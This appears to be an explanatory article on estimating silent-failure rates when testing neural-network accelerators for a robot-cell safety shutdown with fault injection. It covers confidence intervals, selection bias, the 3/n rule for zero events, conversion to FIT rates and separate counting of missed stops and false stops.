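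Even on the same stick, comparing models takes care. ResNet-18 collapsed in 61 of 256 trials (24%), and Kučerák and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as more susceptible by seven percentage points. The interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 15 points, so chance could explain it. But the idle trials show a similar gap, and combining the two sets narrows the interval to between 2 and 13 points. ResNet-50 is probably more susceptible on this stick, though it took about a thousand trials to reach that conclusion. A manufacturer comparing two versions of a shutdown should expect to need at least as many, unless the difference is large.

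### What to divide by

The comparison between models depends on whether crashed trials are counted. During classification, VGG-11 lost accuracy or collapsed in 89 of 256 trials (35%) and ResNet-50 in 86 of 256 (34%). But the stick crashed in 103 of the VGG-11 trials and only 48 of the ResNet-50 trials. Excluding the crashed trials, the rates are 58% for VGG-11 and 41% for ResNet-50.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance that a pulse causes a silent error, and the second gives the chance of an error given that the stick is still replying. If a watchdog stops the arm after every crash, the first is the one that matters to a worker.

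Counting each image as a trial can also count the same failure many times. The researchers applied 256 pulses to the stick and used 512 images in each trial, but after a collapse the same corruption affects every image. Treating the campaign as 131,072 trials would therefore make the interval around 31% misleadingly narrow, at half a percentage point wide. Memon and colleagues avoided this mistake in their proton-beam experiment by counting the 39 "bird" answers as one event and reporting its length separately. They had only two silent episodes, so their 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the estimated rate to nearly four times it.

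A silent failure is counted only if someone checks the answers. Memon and colleagues had the predicted labels for 62 of the 92 blocks of images they started, so they used only a proportional share of the beam exposure to calculate the silent error rate. Using all of the exposure would have treated the unchecked blocks as free of silent errors and made the rate in the wider beam look about a third lower. Their correction still assumes that the unchecked blocks were typical, which may not be true, because the chip had reported correcting memory errors in eight of them.

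### Chosen spots and random spots

An idle stick collapsed in 18% to 29% of trials at the chosen spot, but in only three of 2,750 at random points. That is a rate of 0.11%, with an interval from roughly 0.02% to 0.3%. (The simple formula is unreliable for so few events, so this interval comes from an exact method.)

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. It comes from *selection bias*, because the researchers picked the spot for its silent failures, which are much more common there than on the chip as a whole. The 0.11% isn't the rate for natural disturbances either, since those may not strike the chip's surface evenly.

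Picking the worst spot also exaggerates its failure rate. Suppose a tester tries 100 spots 20 times each, and every spot has a true failure rate of 10%. The worst spot will typically show about six failures, or 30%, by chance. Kučerák and colleagues guarded against this by running fresh trials at the spot they had chosen and excluding the search trials from their rates.

Searching for weak points still makes sense when the aim is to find failures. According to *ISimDL* (2023), existing targeted methods for simulating faults in neural networks quickly reach a point where around 80% of the injected faults cause errors, but they cover only about 20% of the possible faults. Random sampling can reach all possible faults, but most of those it injects have no effect.

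A tester can combine the two approaches if the share of each group is known. Bires and colleagues, who sample some groups of values more heavily than others, weight each group's result by how often its values occur in normal operation:

$$p = \sum_k W_k\, p_k$$

In an invented example, sensitive spots make up 0.4% of a chip's surface and collapse in 25% of trials, while the rest collapses in 0.01%. The average collapse rate for a random spot is 0.11%, no matter how many trials the tester ran on the sensitive ones. A voltage glitch has no location on the chip, so a similar average for glitches would have to group trials by kind of voltage drop and weight each kind by how often it occurs in service. The glitch test can't provide those weights.

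### When nothing goes wrong

If a tester glitches the robot cell's accelerator 3,000 times and finds no silent failures, the earlier formula gives a rate of zero, plus or minus zero, which clearly understates the uncertainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations cannot be used when no events occur.

The useful question is how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If every trial has an independent probability $p$ of a silent failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

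$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 0.1% per trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. The true rate may be far below the limit, but showing that it is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

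The limit also holds only for the conditions tested. If the researchers had stopped their random scan of Intel's stick after 300 points, they would have had about a 72% chance of seeing no clear collapse. They could then have reported an upper limit of 1%. That limit would have been correct for random points, but the stick collapses in more than one trial in six at its sensitive spot.

Short tests can miss failures in the same way. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, the network's accuracy stayed stable through about seven hours of short runs (21 in all) with on-chip learning switched on. The two abrupt drops came during nearly 28 hours of longer runs. At that rate, seven hours of testing would show no drop more than half the time, so the stable short runs were weak evidence of safety.

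Crashes can make a result of zero wrong choices look stronger than it is. None of the 9,040 glitches changed the simulated traffic light's chosen action, which puts the upper limit on the chance of a wrong choice at about 0.03% per glitch. But at least 99% of the glitches crashed the device, so at most about 90 trials show what happens when the program keeps running, and for those the limit is about 3%. A slightly milder disturbance that caused fewer crashes could therefore produce many more wrong choices.

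### From the test bench to the factory

For a given kind of disturbance, the rate of silent failures in service is $\lambda = r \times q$, where $r$ is how often the disturbance reaches the machine and $q$ is the chance that it causes a silent failure. A glitch test can at best estimate $q$, not $r$. The 3,000 trials without a silent failure put an upper limit of 0.1% on $q$, and the table applies that limit to two hypothetical factories.

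| Invented site | Disturbances like the test glitch | Upper limit on silent failures | Failures per billion hours (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its supply with heavy machinery | 12 a year | One in 83 years | 1,370 |
| Has a well-filtered supply | One in 100 years | One in 100,000 years | 1.1 |

Both rows have the same test result. At the first site, the limit is 137 times the strictest budget for road vehicles, 10 FIT, although the true rate there might still be acceptable. At the second site, the limit would fit within that budget.

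Particle-beam tests escape this problem because physicists have measured $r$. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) explains the conversion: divide the errors by the number of particles that hit each square centimetre, then multiply by the natural rate. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put that rate at 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, $1.18 \times 10^{11}$ neutrons per square centimetre flipped 492 bits in the memory that holds the network's weights. The natural rate for that memory is therefore

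$$\frac{492}{1.18 \times 10^{11}} \times 13 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-8} \text{ flips per hour}$$

or 54 FIT, about one flipped bit in 2,100 years. Most of those flips would do no harm, because the network used only about 4% of the memory.

Voltage drops have no equivalent of the 13 neutrons. A manufacturer could record the supply voltage at customers' sites for a year or two, but a rare kind of drop might not occur in that time. The manufacturer would then have only an upper limit for $r$, as well as for $q$. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits compounds the pessimism, so their product is more cautious than a 95% limit needs to be.

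### Counting stops instead of correct labels

The experiments on Intel's stick measured accuracy, which is reasonable for a network that sorts photographs but a poor substitute for counting safety stops. Suppose 5 of the 512 test images showed a person. A fault that made the network miss all five would lower its accuracy by just under one percentage point, and the trial would count as "unchanged". Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, so two detectors that are each wrong 50 times in 1,000 have the same accuracy even if one misses 50 workers and the other stops the arm 50 times when nobody is there.

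*Average precision*, the standard score for object detectors, pools the detections from all images and ranks them by confidence. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, flipped single bits in simulated detectors and found that the score could understate or overstate the effect of the faults. For Faster R-CNN, it changed by less than 0.1% on a set of street scenes, while 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. For YOLOv3, it fell from 89.4% to 34.4% in the worst case, although the faults silently corrupted no more than 4.2% of images in any of the tests. The faults had filled a few images with false objects at high confidence.

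Qutub and colleagues count the images in which a fault adds a false object or removes a real one. They count infinities and "not a number" values separately, because software can detect those. *Global Clipper* (2024) adapts this measure, but its worked example combines both kinds of error in one percentage. Tests of a safety shutdown should keep them separate, because software can trigger a stop when it finds an invalid value but not when a fault removes a worker from the detections.

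Counting wrong outputs can also overstate the danger. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports 2,400 simulated faults in the graphics processor of a driving system. Of these, 1.9% silently corrupted the commands to the car, but none led to a safety breach. The researchers stopped at 800 faults in each of three driving scenarios because they had seen no breaches and each scenario took 2.7 days. By the $3/n$ rule, the breach rate could still be as high as 0.4% in any one scenario.

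Newer tests measure what the machine does. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected an embedded Nvidia computer to a driving simulator and recorded collisions, near-collisions, distances between vehicles and completed manoeuvres. When the computer lost 10% of its camera frames, one driving system completed 94% of its runs behind another vehicle but only 55% of its overtaking runs. The scene can matter as much as the fault, so a test of the robot cell should include workers who walk in quickly or from the side, as well as workers who stand in plain view.

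For a learned shutdown, each trial should end in one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop issued | A person is in the stop zone and the arm stops in time | The shutdown works |
| Stop missed | A person is in the stop zone, the arm does not stop in time and nothing raises an alarm | Silent failure |
| False stop | The arm stops although nobody is there | Lost production |
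| Detected failure | The accelerator hangs or reports an error | Safe only if the arm also stops |

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) similarly counts a car's unsafe distances separately from its unnecessary braking. Unnecessary braking is a hazard on a road, whereas a false stop in a robot cell mostly costs money.

If the tester glitches the accelerator while the cell is empty and the arm keeps running, the trial looks normal even if the network has failed, because no stop was required. The tester should therefore bring a person-shaped target into the cell after every glitch, before reloading the network, to check for a missed stop.

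Some missed stops would have happened without the glitch. A detector that misses one approach in a thousand on a healthy chip will miss about three in 3,000 trials. The tester needs to run the same scenes without glitches, preferably just as many times, to find out how many of the missed stops the glitches caused.
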